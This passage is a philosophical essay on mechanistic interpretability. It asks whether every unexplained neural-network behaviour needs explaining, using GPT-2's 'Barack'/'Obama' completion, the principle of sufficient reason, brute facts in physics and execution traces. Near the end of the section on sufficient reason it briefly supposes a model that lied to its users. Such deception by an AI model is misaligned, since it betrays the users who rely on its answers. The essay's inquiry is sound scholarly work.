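# Must every unexplained behaviour of a neural network be explained?

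## The demand for explanation and the argument behind it

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts do. Researchers in the field often assume that a behaviour nobody can yet explain has an explanation somewhere inside the network, and that somebody should find it. For example, given the word "Barack", GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually continues with "Obama". Even this simple behaviour raises the questions of what it would take to explain it and whether it needs explaining.

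A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. It passes input numbers through a series of layers, which multiply them, add them and apply simple non-linear operations to produce output numbers. The intermediate numbers that the layers produce for a given input are called activations. A training algorithm, rather than an engineer, chooses the weights. It starts from random values, runs the network on a huge body of text, compares the network's prediction of each next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Dario Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, likens this to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

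GPT-2 outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a separate program then picks one, sometimes by a random draw. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the model, a deterministic function, from the larger software system around it, and they treat the model as the subject of mechanistic interpretability. So a behaviour is a fact about what a network outputs, on one input or over a range of inputs. Here the behaviour is that GPT-2 gives "Obama" a high probability after "Barack".

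### What an explanation of "Obama" might look like

Nothing about this behaviour is hidden in the ordinary sense. Anyone with a copy of GPT-2 can read every weight, compute the output for any input and change any activation to see what happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to being a physicist who could measure and move each atom at will. Anyone with the model can also print the execution trace, the complete record of the arithmetic that turns this input into its output, but few people would understand the behaviour much better after reading it.

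Interpretability researchers want a mechanistic explanation, which accounts for a behaviour in terms of the network's internal parts, what they do and how they interact. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the aim is to learn which algorithm the model implements, whereas older methods only showed which inputs or neurons correlate with its behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the working assumptions behind this aim: activations encode the variables of an internal computation ("features"), successive layers combine features in structured "circuits", and the circuits together implement algorithms that people can partly describe.

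Parts of such an account exist for "Barack". Elhage and colleagues begin with the simplest possible transformer (the type of network GPT-2 is), which has no layers. A matrix W_E turns the current token into a list of numbers, a second matrix W_U turns that list into a score for each possible next token, and the whole model is the product W_U W_E. Because nothing carries information from earlier words, such a model can at best approximate bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows each other token. In bigger transformers, the same product is one term in a sum and acts as a direct path from input to output that bypasses every layer. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this path often helps to represent word pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

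*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) found something similar in models of more realistic size. It searched fully trained language models of up to a billion parameters for the smallest set of weights that would still predict the next token from the current token alone. Such sets could contain less than 0.2% of the model's parameters, and the full model's performance depended critically on them. They lay mostly in the first MLP layer, which processes each token position separately. The 2021 account puts the association in a slightly different place, but Elhage and colleagues worked mainly with toy models that had no MLP layers, so the two results need not conflict.

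A complete version of this account for GPT-2 would show where the association is stored and how it reaches the output, but not why the name is "Obama" rather than another name, because that depends on an election and what people wrote about it.

Brown (2021), in *An Epistemological Challenge to Ontological Bruteness*, separates "why" questions into requests for a cause, for a ground (what makes the fact obtain) and for a purpose. For a behaviour of GPT-2, the cause would be found in the training text, the ground in the weights and the arithmetic, and the purpose in the training objective, which rewards correct predictions. Brown counts a fact as explained once somebody has a positive answer to at least one of these questions. By that standard, a person who knows that GPT-2 learned from web pages, and that web pages mention Barack Obama, already has at least a partial explanation without having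 looked at the weights.

An interpretability researcher would reply that this is the wrong kind of explanation, and the field's definitions support that reply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic only if it concerns the model itself, refers to real things rather than convenient fictions, traces an unbroken causal chain from start to finish, and could turn out false. Demanding this kind of explanation is much narrower than demanding an explanation of any kind, and much of the argument below depends on treating the two demands as the same.

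### Four conditions that "unexplained" runs together

Brown points out that when we call a fact unexplained, we are describing the person who is asking. We mean that somebody does not know the answer, which leaves open whether there is one. The word can cover at least four different situations.

The most common case is that a behaviour is **not yet explained**, either because nobody has looked for an explanation or because nobody has found one so far. Vintiadis (2018), in *There is Nothing (Really) Wrong with Emergent Brute Facts*, calls such facts "epistemically brute", meaning that we treat them as basic for now because the explanation is not available to us. The great majority of language model behaviours are presumably unexplained in this sense, if only because there are so many of them.

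A behaviour might also be **not explainable by humans**. Vintiadis has a separate category for facts that have an explanation humans cannot grasp, and names it after the "mysterians", philosophers who think consciousness is such a fact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the equivalent for networks. Some of the concepts that a machine uses but humans don't understand can be taught, with effort or a good translation. Any that cannot are "alien concepts", and if a network relied heavily on them, explaining it to people might be impossible. Nobody knows whether networks contain many. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), an introduction to the field, lists the limits of human comprehension among the open problems.

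The philosophers' classifications have no separate category for behaviour that is **not explainable briefly**, but this condition matters a great deal for neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie explanation to compression. A swinging pendulum produces an endless series of positions, and an equation with a starting point reproduces them all. The series therefore has structure, meaning regularity that lets us describe it more briefly than by listing it. A network that has memorised ten thousand randomly matched pairs of words has learned something, and each pair is easy to understand, but no account of which word goes with which will be much shorter than the list itself.

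Explanations can be long for other reasons too. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, considers how one might explain why a model the size of GPT-3 treats "happy" and "smile" as correlated. It examines the hope of finding an explanation with at most 175 billion parameters, as many as the model has. No person could understand an explanation that long, although an algorithm might be able to use it. In practice, long explanations are often incomprehensible, but a short one could also be hard to understand if it relied on an alien concept, and a very long one could consist entirely of simple steps.

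Finally, a fact may be **not explainable at all**. No being, however intelligent or patient, could find an explanation, because none exists. Vintiadis calls these facts "ontologically brute" and mentions the existence of the universe and the values of the physical constants as possible examples. Only facts of this kind are brute in the sense that matters to the argument. The random word pairs do not qualify, since each has a cause in the training data. In general, a network's output on a given input is unlikely to qualify either, since anyone can derive GPT-2's output, for example, line by line from its weights and input. This separates it from the facts whose possibility Vintiadis defends, which depend on a physical base but have no explanation in terms of it, as some philosophers believe of consciousness.

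Even a long, failed search for an explanation therefore gives very little support to the claim that a behaviour is brute. Conversely, proving that there are no brute facts would not show that any particular explanation is short, or that a human could follow it.

### The argument in five steps

The demand for explanation has an argument behind it, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Every fact has an explanation.
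2. A model's behaviour is a fact.
3. The explanation of that fact lies in the model's mechanism.
4. That explanation can be found and understood.
5. Where we lack it, we ought to seek it.

This argument is a reconstruction. Few researchers state all of it, and many would hesitate over some step if they saw it written down. But the separate steps are easy to find in the literature.

Step (1) is the principle of sufficient reason, which Leibniz named. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2010) states it as the claim that for every fact F, there must be a sufficient reason why F is the case. Interpretability papers rarely mention the principle, but it is implicit in the feeling that something must account for an odd result.

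Step (2) is mostly harmless, but it involves an unstated choice about which fact to explain. GPT-2 favours "Obama" after "Barack", and it also completes the names of most well-known politicians correctly. An explanation of the general fact may not explain much about the particular one, so a demand to explain "the behaviour" is incomplete until somebody specifies which fact they mean.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the clearest statement of step (3). They hold that the reason a model makes a prediction is contained in its internal mechanisms. They call this the Explanatory View and contrast it with the view of a network as a black box that extrapolates from data. The "Barack" case gives some reason to doubt the Explanatory View, because so much of the explanation lies outside the network.

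Step (4) claims that we can find the explanation and that we can understand it. Two of the most careful treatments of this step present it as a conjecture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the claim about understanding the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems; in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form is true, but they acknowledge that they offer no argument for it. The Alignment Research Center considers finding a human-comprehensible explanation a considerably higher bar than finding any explanation at all. Even for the lower bar, it reports neither a strong argument that an efficient search will always succeed nor a compelling counterexample.

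Step (5) has the most practical interest. Amodei traces many of the risks of AI to the opacity of the models. Developers who do not understand the internal mechanisms, he argues, cannot reliably predict harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out. In *returning to arc*, the Alignment Research Center's executive director describes the organisation's agenda as building techniques to find mechanistic explanations of network behaviour, then using them to detect and address misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Both arguments appeal to consequences, and neither relies on the premise that every fact has an explanation. This suggests that the overall argument depends less on step (1) than the order of its steps implies.

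### Holding one step without another

The five steps are largely independent. A person can consistently accept that every fact has an explanation and deny that we ought to look for it. An explanation of "Barack" and "Obama" at the level of individual weights surely exists in some form, but a developer who wants to know whether GPT-2 is safe to use would learn almost nothing from it and could put the effort elsewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related point when they call explanations "value-laden". How fine-grained an explanation has to be depends on whether the interpreter wants to steer a model crudely, give guarantees about it or satisfy scientific curiosity.

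The converse, that a person can reject step (1) and still have good reason to investigate, is more contentious. The philosopher Fatema Amijee has argued that anyone who inquires is committed to the principle of sufficient reason, at least if they have not yet come across a brute fact. Kappes (2023) sets out her reasoning in *Fundamentality and Rationally Open-Ended Endeavours*. To inquire into a fact is to seek to explain it, which requires intending to explain it. Anyone who rationally intends to do something believes that she can do it. An inquirer must therefore believe that she can explain the fact, and hence that it has an explanation. If this were right, anyone who took up step (5) would also be committed to step (1).

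Kappes answers with two examples of people who search rationally without being sure they will succeed. A woman whose plane has crashed in the desert walks into the dunes for help without knowing whether there is any. Biologists went to Ball's Pyramid, a rock in the Pacific, to look for a stick insect that many had thought extinct, and when they arrived they were not certain that any survived. Kappes concludes that the link between intention and belief is too strong, and proposes that a rational inquirer needs only beliefs that are compatible with success, or some minimum degree of confidence in it. His subject is metaphysics, but the reply also applies to neural networks. A researcher who opens up a network to look for structure behind a strange behaviour needs only a reasonable chance of finding it and a result worth having, not certainty that the structure exists.

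Brown goes further. He grants, for the sake of argument, that every version of the principle of sufficient reason is false, so that at least one brute fact exists, but he maintains that it is still never reasonable to conclude that a particular unexplained fact is brute. (He wants to defend a premise in certain arguments for the existence of God.) If he is right, an interpretability researcher should never stop investigating a behaviour because she has concluded that it has no explanation. She may still stop for other reasons, such as the effort required, and she can leave "Barack" unexplained without taking a view on brute facts.

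## The principle of sufficient reason and its rivals

Step (1) of the argument, that every fact has an explanation, is known as the principle of sufficient reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it back to the early Greek philosopher Anaximander. According to Aristotle, Anaximander argued that the Earth stays where it is because it lies at the centre of the universe, where nothing favours movement in one direction over another. Later philosophers used the principle to argue that God exists and that no two things are exactly alike. An interpretability researcher who expects an odd output to have an explanation needs only a much weaker principle.

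### What Spinoza and Leibniz held

Spinoza and Leibniz held the principle in a very strong form. In the *Ethics*, Spinoza requires for each thing "a cause, or reason, both for its existence and for its nonexistence". He uses this requirement in one of his arguments that God exists. Nothing could explain God's nonexistence, he argues, because nothing outside God could prevent God from existing, and God's nature, unlike that of a square circle, contains no contradiction.

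In the *Monadology* (1714) Leibniz held that every fact and every true assertion has a sufficient reason why it is so and not otherwise. He added that "most of the time these reasons cannot be known to us", and his theory of truth shows why he thought so. Leibniz held that a statement is true when the concept of its subject contains the concept of its predicate, as the concept of a bachelor contains being unmarried. He believed that this holds even for historical facts, so that the complete concept of Caesar contains the crossing of the Rubicon. But we would need an analysis with infinitely many steps to find it there, and only God can see the connection. Leibniz therefore offers no support for step (4), the claim that we can find and understand the explanation of a behaviour.

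### Narrower and weaker versions

Other philosophers have defended the principle for a smaller class of facts. In *The Principle of Sufficient Reason*, Pruss (2006) defends it for contingent facts, which are facts that could have been otherwise. OpenAI's release of a model with the particular weights of GPT-2 is a contingent fact. Once we fix those weights and the input "Barack", however, the high probability of "Obama" follows by arithmetic and could not have been different. Pruss's version therefore covers the release of the weights but not the calculation. Mathematical facts would need a separate principle, such as Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

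Versions of the principle also differ in what counts as a reason. Hume challenged the maxim that whatever begins to exist has a cause. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta states the principle in terms of grounds, as when a glass's molecular structure makes it fragile. GPT-2's behaviour is caused by its training and grounded in its weights. The training alone would satisfy a causal version of the principle, so such a version does not imply that the explanation lies inside the network.

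The principle can also be read as either a claim about the world (the factive reading) or a rule for inquiry (the regulative reading). A single brute fact would refute the claim. Under the rule, someone who meets a fact with no apparent explanation should keep looking for one.

Philosophers usually associate the regulative reading with Kant. He argued that we could not experience events as following one another in an objective order unless a version of the principle held for them, but he denied that it could give us knowledge of anything beyond experience. His critic Salomon Maimon described the search for sufficient reasons as an infinite task for science and philosophy, in which we can approach a complete explanation of the world but never reach it. Maimon pointed out that Newton's system had explained astronomical facts that the medieval philosopher Maimonides thought inexplicable.

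### Why anyone should believe it

Leibniz argued inductively that since we know of many facts that have a sufficient reason and of none that lacks one, it is reasonable to assume that all facts have one. But we could hardly have found a counterexample even if some existed, because whenever we fail to find a reason, we can suppose that it is hidden.

Émilie du Châtelet, who published a treatise on physics in 1740, argued that we rely on the principle all the time. She is certain that her room is as she left it, because nobody has entered since. If things could happen for no reason, the furniture might have rearranged itself. When two balls balance on a pair of scales, we conclude that they weigh the same, which would not follow if scales could stay level for no reason. Some commentators think the scales example also shows that the reasons must be accessible to us, since otherwise an undetectable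 cause might be holding the scales level.

Du Châtelet's examples show that we count on unexplained events being rare or orderly, but not that such events never happen. If one chair in a billion moved by itself each century, she could still expect the furniture in her room to stay where she left it.

Leibniz also argued from "requisites", the conditions a thing needs to exist. He reasoned that if a thing does not exist, it must lack one of them. A thing with all its requisites therefore exists, and together they are its sufficient reason. The usual objection is that a thing might have all its requisites and still fail to exist, as a brute fact. Della Rocca (2023), in *A New Defense of the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, defends Leibniz by arguing that one of a thing's requisites is that it does not brutely fail to exist. A thing that has all its requisites, including this one, cannot fail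 to exist in the way the objection supposes.

*No Easy Road To PSR* (2024) disputes that this is a non-trivial requisite. The distinction matters because a thing's existence is trivially a condition of its own existence. If such conditions counted, a thing's requisites would always suffice for it, but they would explain nothing.

### Della Rocca's challenge to draw a line

A better-known argument starts from judgements that most people share. In *Adventures in Rationalism*, Della Rocca collects cases in which we reject a possibility because nothing would explain it. He calls such reasoning an "explicability argument".

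His opening example comes from Archimedes. If a balance is the same on both sides and carries equal weights, it will stay level, because there is no reason for one side rather than the other to sink. In another example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, surgeons divide a person's brain and put the halves into two new bodies. Both resulting people have all the original person's memories and character traits. The original person cannot be identical to both, since they are two different people. It would be arbitrary to identify the original with one rather than the other, so Parfit concludes that the original is neither.

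Della Rocca then turns to questions about the nature of things, such as what makes a causal series causal. Many philosophers would not accept that some series are causal and others are not, with nothing to account for the difference. They make similar demands about consciousness and moral goodness. Della Rocca asks why they should not also ask what makes an existing thing exist. If that question must always have an answer, then everything that exists has an explanation, which is the principle of sufficient reason.

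Anyone who accepts the earlier arguments but rejects the last one has to draw a line between them. Della Rocca, who first published the argument in the 2010 paper *PSR*, insists that the line must be principled. An arbitrary line would itself be a brute fact, and an opponent cannot assume there are brute facts when that is the point in dispute. Della Rocca has looked for a principled line and says he cannot find one.

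We expect the balance to stay level because we know that the forces on its two sides determine its movement and that equal forces cancel. But an atomic nucleus that decays by emitting a particle can be perfectly symmetrical, so that nothing favours one direction, and a detector will still find the particle in only one direction. If the reasoning about the balance held everywhere, the particle could never leave. It is therefore not arbitrary to apply that reasoning only where we have grounds to believe that a system's state determines what it does next.

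Neural network training gives an example where the principle of sufficient reason works. If two units in a layer start with identical connections, a standard training algorithm will adjust them identically at every step, so they will never come to do different jobs. Engineers start networks from random weights partly for this reason.

The step from causation to existence is also open to doubt, because it confuses two questions. To ask what causation is is to ask what makes any series causal. The corresponding question about existence is what it is for anything to exist, which differs from why a particular thing exists. A person could have a complete theory of existence and still believe that some things exist for no reason.

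Even if every proposed line failed, Della Rocca's opponent could answer that an unexplained line may still have a justification that nobody has found. This answer does not appeal to a brute fact.

Accepting the principle without restriction, as Della Rocca does, also has consequences that are very hard to believe, as he readily admits. Suppose that two objects, A and B, are five feet apart. By the principle, something must ground this relation. Neither A alone nor B alone can do so, since each has an equal claim. If A and B together ground it, their being together is another relation, which needs its own ground. Della Rocca concludes that no relation is real, including distinctness, so there is at most one thing. There may not be even one, because we can understand a thing only through its properties, which requires the thing to be distinct from them. At the end of his paper, he compares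 the principle to a ladder that we must kick away after climbing it.

Most people will conclude that Della Rocca's argument went wrong somewhere. Melamed, a Spinoza specialist, questions whether Della Rocca may infer that there is no such fact when no explanation for it is available. The mathematician Leonhard Euler complained in the eighteenth century that some of the principle's defenders made a similar mistake, carelessly declaring things impossible when they merely did not know the causes. The inference would be absurd for a neural network, because its output is on record whether or not anyone can explain it.

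### Hume's objection

Hume held that the ideas of a cause and of its effect are distinct, so we can conceive of an object coming into existence without conceiving of a cause. Because this involves no contradiction, no purely conceptual argument can show that everything that begins to exist has a cause.

A defender of the principle can reply that imagining a stone without imagining its cause is different from imagining a stone that has no cause. When we picture a stone appearing on an empty table, we leave out its origin, and it is not obvious that we have pictured it as having none. Pruss is among those who defend the principle against Hume on this point. Even if Hume is right, his argument shows only that the principle is not true by definition. It could still be true of the actual world, as a law of nature is.

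### Does the principle make everything necessary?

A more damaging objection is that, if the principle is true, nothing could have been different. Peter van Inwagen and Jonathan Bennett each published a version in the 1980s. Della Rocca presents the objection roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that there are contingent truths, and let C be the conjunction of all of them. C is contingent too, since it would have been false if any part of it had been.
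2. By the principle of sufficient reason, C has a sufficient reason, R.
3. A sufficient reason necessitates what it explains, so it is impossible for R to be true and C false.
4. R is either necessary or contingent.
5. If R is necessary, then C is necessary, because whatever a necessary truth necessitates is itself necessary. That contradicts (1).
6. If R is contingent, then R is one of the truths that make up C. In explaining C, it therefore explains itself. But a truth that explained itself would depend on nothing else and could not have been false, so R would be necessary after all.
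7. So C has no sufficient reason. Either the principle is false or there are no contingent truths.

Della Rocca accepts that there are no contingent truths. On his view, Barack Obama could not have lost the 2012 election, and nobody could ever have acted differently. Van Inwagen finds it easier to give up the principle of sufficient reason, and most philosophers agree with him.

Those who want to keep both the principle and contingency have to reject a premise. Leibniz tried to save contingency by redefining it. He proposed that a truth is necessary if we can demonstrate it by analysing its concepts in a finite number of steps, and contingent if the analysis never ends. This preserves a distinction between two kinds of truth, but it is hard to see how the length of an analysis could make it possible for Caesar not to have crossed the Rubicon.

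Pruss denies (3) and keeps a principle of sufficient reason by weakening what "sufficient" means. On his view, an explanation need not guarantee what it explains. A person's reasons for taking a job can explain her decision even if she could have turned it down with the same reasons in mind. If the most fundamental explanations also work this way, a necessary R could explain a contingent C. But such an explanation does not settle why she took the job rather than refusing it, and Leibniz wanted a reason why things are so "and not otherwise".

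Step (6) also assumes that whatever explains a conjunction explains each of its parts. One might reject this assumption, because some cases cast doubt on it even though it looks obvious. Suppose two old friends are in the same café because they arranged to meet there. The arrangement explains why both are in the café, but one of them works there and would have been in anyway.

Dasgupta restricts the principle instead. He separates substantive facts, for which it makes sense to ask for a ground, from "autonomous" facts, for which it does not. Mathematicians do not try to prove a definition or regard it as an unproved theorem, and Dasgupta suggests that facts about the essence of things may be autonomous in the same way. In his version of the principle, every substantive fact is ultimately grounded in autonomous facts. Explanations therefore end in autonomous facts, which are not brute, because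 a brute fact could have had an explanation but has none.

This restriction answers van Inwagen only if some autonomous facts are contingent. If all of them are necessary, and grounds necessitate what they ground, then every fact is necessary. But if some are contingent, a critic will ask why the question "why this and not something else?" makes no sense for them.

Della Rocca argues that anyone who restricts the principle in Dasgupta's way is still committed to radical monism, and therefore to the unrestricted principle. In *Is There Reason to Believe the Principle of Sufficient Reason?*, Walters grants this for the sake of argument but maintains that nobody could have a reason to believe the unrestricted principle.

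### Brute facts in physics

These arguments are all a priori, but physics offers candidates for brute facts that scientists take seriously. The simplest is when a particular radioactive atom decays. An atom of radium-226 has an even chance of decaying within about 1,600 years. Physicists can explain why radium is unstable and why half of any large sample will decay in that time, but not why one atom decayed this morning while an identical atom beside it did not. According to standard quantum mechanics, there is nothing more to know, because the two atoms were in exactly the same state.

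Pruss can say that the atom's instability explains its decay without guaranteeing it. This is a fair answer to why the atom decayed at all, but it does not explain why the atom decayed this morning rather than tomorrow.

A determinist might suspect a hidden difference between the two atoms. A theorem by the physicist John Bell excludes such a difference only if distant events cannot influence each other instantaneously, and a deterministic theory that David Bohm proposed in 1952 allows such influence. Brandon and Carson (1996) therefore overstate the theorem in *The Indeterministic Character of Evolutionary Theory* when they hold that it invalidates any deterministic account of this kind. Whether the moment of decay is a brute fact depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Brandon and Carson are more persuasive when they argue that quantum events can have large-scale effects, since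 a chance mutation in a single DNA molecule can end up changing a whole population.

Bell's theorem concerns pairs of particles that leave a common source and travel to distant detectors. Each detector can measure in one of two ways and gives the result +1 or −1. Each detector's results look like a series of coin tosses, but the two series are correlated. We usually explain a correlation by supposing that one event causes the other or that both have a common cause. If two colleagues fall ill on the same night, one may have infected the other, or they may have eaten at the same restaurant.

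The correlated particles are hard to explain in either way. *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument and the Bell Inequalities*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the measurements can be so far apart in space and so close together in time that a signal between them would have to travel faster than light, which physicists generally assume is impossible.

The obvious common cause would be a set of instructions that each pair carries from the source. The instructions would fix results A and A′ for the two possible measurements on the left, and B and B′ for the two on the right, each +1 or −1. The quantity AB − AB′ + A′B + A′B′ equals A(B − B′) + A′(B + B′). One of the brackets is always zero and the other is +2 or −2, so the quantity is always +2 or −2. Its average over many pairs therefore cannot exceed 2, provided the instructions do not depend on which measurements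 the experimenters will choose. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments have found averages above 2.

Fine (1989), in *Do Correlations Need to be Explained?*, argues that physicists need not go on looking for an explanation of quantum correlations. Anyone who accepts quantum mechanics as indeterministic already accepts that individual results have no explanation, yet long runs of them show stable frequencies. A correlation is a pattern between two such runs. If we do not need to explain the pattern within each run, Fine sees no reason to treat the pattern between them differently. Bas van Fraassen took a similar position in 1985, proposing that we admit we have no explanation of the correlations but refuse to consider them mysterious. *EPR* (2022) criticises his proposal and maintains that they are still a mystery.

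Other philosophers think the correlations can be explained. Healey (2012), in *How to Use Quantum Theory Locally to Explain "Non-Local" Correlations*, argues that quantum theory itself helps to explain them without conflicting with relativity. *Quantum Holism* proposes a common ground instead of a common cause, arguing that the two particles are connected because they are fragments of a larger whole. Cushing doubts whether people can truly understand quantum phenomena, rather than just accept the formalism and certain irreducible correlations, and is wary of accounts that merely redefine terms.

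This dispute is still open, so physics has not refuted the principle of sufficient reason. But physics does show that a successful science can do without the principle, and it challenges Brown's claim that we should never conclude that a particular fact is brute. The case for brute facts in physics rests on a very well-tested theory that leaves no room for the missing explanation, and on a proof that the most natural ways of adding one conflict with experiment. It does not rest on a failed search for an explanation. Nobody has a comparable theory or proof for the behaviour of a neural network.

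### How much of this step (1) needs

What we know about neural networks suggests that their behaviour is not a brute fact, meaning a fact with no explanation, since anyone with the weights and the input can recompute the output. Hardware sometimes adds numbers in a different order, which changes the result very slightly, but then the order is part of the explanation. If a program picks the next token at random, the choice usually follows from the starting value of a pseudorandom number generator. If the randomness comes from a physical source instead, any brute fact is about that source and not about the network.

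So step (1) needs only determinism to hold of behaviours, in the modest sense that a network's weights and input, together with the rules of arithmetic, fix its output. The same goes for behaviours over a range of inputs, since each output in the range is fixed in this way. This is far weaker than the principle of sufficient reason, which also requires an explanation of why the universe exists and of when a radium atom decays. Van Inwagen's argument does not apply to it, because that argument depends on asking for the reason for all contingent truths at once. The weights of GPT-2 explain its preference for "Obama", and they could have been different if OpenAI had trained the model on different text. A person can agree with Hume, van Inwagen and Fine on every point and still accept that each behaviour of GPT-2 has some explanation.

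Even the strongest version of the principle, however, is too weak to support the later steps. Step (3) locates the explanation in the model's mechanism, but the claim that there is a sufficient reason for "Obama" doesn't settle whether that reason is a circuit, an execution trace or a history of the training data.

The principle does not support step (4) either, as Leibniz knew. The reading of du Châtelet on which reasons must be accessible to us comes closest to supporting it. But that requirement was meant to exclude hidden causes that might be interfering with the scales. Someone who has GPT-2's weights and can rerun the calculation has already excluded such causes, and may still have no idea how the model works.

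Only the regulative reading offers any support for step (5), because it is a rule about what to do. But the rule applies equally to every fact. A researcher who followed it strictly would have the same duty to investigate the ninth decimal place of the probability that GPT-2 gives to "Obama" as to find out why a model had lied to its users.

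## Why the full record of a computation is not the explanation wanted

Step (3) of the argument is that the explanation of a behaviour lies in the model's mechanism. In one sense this is true of every behaviour, because every output has an execution trace, the full record of the arithmetic that produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the trace the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it amounts to a formal proof. If a network f outputs y on input x, the trace proves that f(x) = y. The trace is complete and exact, but, as the "Barack" example showed, reading it hardly helps anyone understand the behaviour.

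### What the trace leaves out

One problem with the full record is its length. The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights and uses nearly all of them for every token, so the record for a single token contains more than a billion multiplications. Someone who checked one per second would need almost fifty years.

A much smaller network would have a readable trace, but that trace would still cover only one input. A researcher cannot tell from the trace for "Barack" whether GPT-2 completes "Angela" with "Merkel" in the same way. She could collect both traces and a thousand more, but she would still have to work out what they have in common, which is the explanation she wanted.

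The trace also records only what happened. A mechanic who understands brakes doesn't have to drain the fluid to know that a car won't stop properly without it. A researcher can change any activation in GPT-2 and run the network again, but this only gives her another trace, and there are far too many possible changes to try them all. She wants to know beforehand which changes would turn "Obama" into something else.

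These complaints may only reflect the reader's limits. A being with unlimited memory and speed could compute the output for every input and every change, and might feel that nothing remained to explain. If so, that counts against the argument for step (3), because the principle of sufficient reason does not imply that an explanation will suit a reader with a human memory and lifespan.

### A definition that the trace satisfies

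Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions for a mechanistic explanation are that it be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the neural network alone and accounts for the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. People often explain a chatbot's answer by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. This is not a model-level explanation because it explains the larger system, in which the network runs many times and takes in its own earlier output.

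An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation gives a cause for each event, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. They suggest that some explanations of neural networks have a similar weakness, such as one from 2023 that relies on the hypothesised "efficiency" of circuits.

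A causal-mechanistic explanation goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. If we say that a metal rod expanded because all metals expand when heated, we cite a law but leave out the mechanism. The mechanism is that heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them and so lengthens the rod. Explanations that appeal to a purpose also leave gaps. Saying that GPT-2 predicted "Obama" because training rewarded that prediction leaves out the steps between the input and the output.

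Finally, an explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it is wrong. Hardly any experiment could count against the claim that a group of neurons "has something to do with politicians". But a single experiment could refute the claim that GPT-2 will stop completing politicians' names if we delete those neurons.

The execution trace meets all four conditions. It concerns the network alone, refers to actual weights and activations, has no gaps, and would be false if it contained a single wrong sum. The definition therefore does not distinguish the explanation researchers want from the trace they already have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the conditions only as necessary for an explanation to count as mechanistic, and say that a good one should also be compact and use the features the network learned in training. They leave the question of what makes one mechanistic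 explanation better than another to later work.

### Matching the steps as well as the answer

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose a measure of how well an explanation fits a network. Many researchers check only behavioural faithfulness, which is whether the explanation and the network give the same outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the intermediate steps to agree too. Suppose the network's activations at layer i are x_i on some input, and the explanation predicts s_i. The explanation is "explanatorily faithful" over a set of inputs to the extent that s_i matches x_i at every layer.

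A network might work out what a clock will show a given number of hours from now. A table with 144 entries, one for each combination of starting hour and number of hours, gives all the right answers. But if the network represents each hour as a position on a circle and gets its answer by rotating that position, the table has perfect behavioural faithfulness but the wrong steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a 2023 analysis of a network that did this kind of arithmetic as an explanation whose steps do match the network's.

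However, the trace also gets a perfect score on this measure, since the values it contains are the network's activations. The more exactly we require the steps to match, the closer an explanation must come to repeating the trace. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a related remark by Dmitry Vaintrob, that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that an explanation at the highest precision would capture a lot of noise along with whatever is useful.

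We can better describe what is wrong with the trace by using a distinction the neuroscientist David Marr made in his 1982 book on vision. He separated three levels of understanding a machine that processes information. At the computational level, we ask what the goal of the computation is and why it is appropriate. At the algorithmic level, we ask how the machine represents its inputs and outputs and what procedure turns one into the other. At the implementation level, we ask how physical parts carry out that procedure. For example, a cash register computes the total of a customer's purchases. It may do this by adding columns of digits and carrying, and it may use either gears or transistors.

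When GPT-2 processes "Barack", its task at the computational level is to predict the next token. At the algorithmic level, it might do this by looking up which word usually follows which. The trace belongs to the implementation level, where we can see everything about GPT-2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations at the two higher levels, detailed enough for a programmer to turn into a working program.

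A complete account of the lowest level does not guarantee that an informative higher-level account exists. An engineer designing a cash register starts with a procedure, so there is certainly one for someone else to find. Training adjusts a network's weights directly, so we have to discover whether they carry out a procedure that anyone could state.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that something inside neural networks often corresponds to the structure of the world, because otherwise the networks' accurate predictions about new data would be a miracle. This is a reasonable argument about networks that generalise well, but it gives little reason to think that a particular odd output reflects such structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a network may have memorised some of its answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

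### Glitch tokens

Even when a strange behaviour has a short and satisfying explanation, most of that explanation may lie outside the network. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found an example by accident while sorting the 50,257 tokens of the GPT vocabulary into clusters with similar embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens. When they looked for the token nearest the centre of each cluster, the same odd strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these had embeddings close to the average of all the embeddings.

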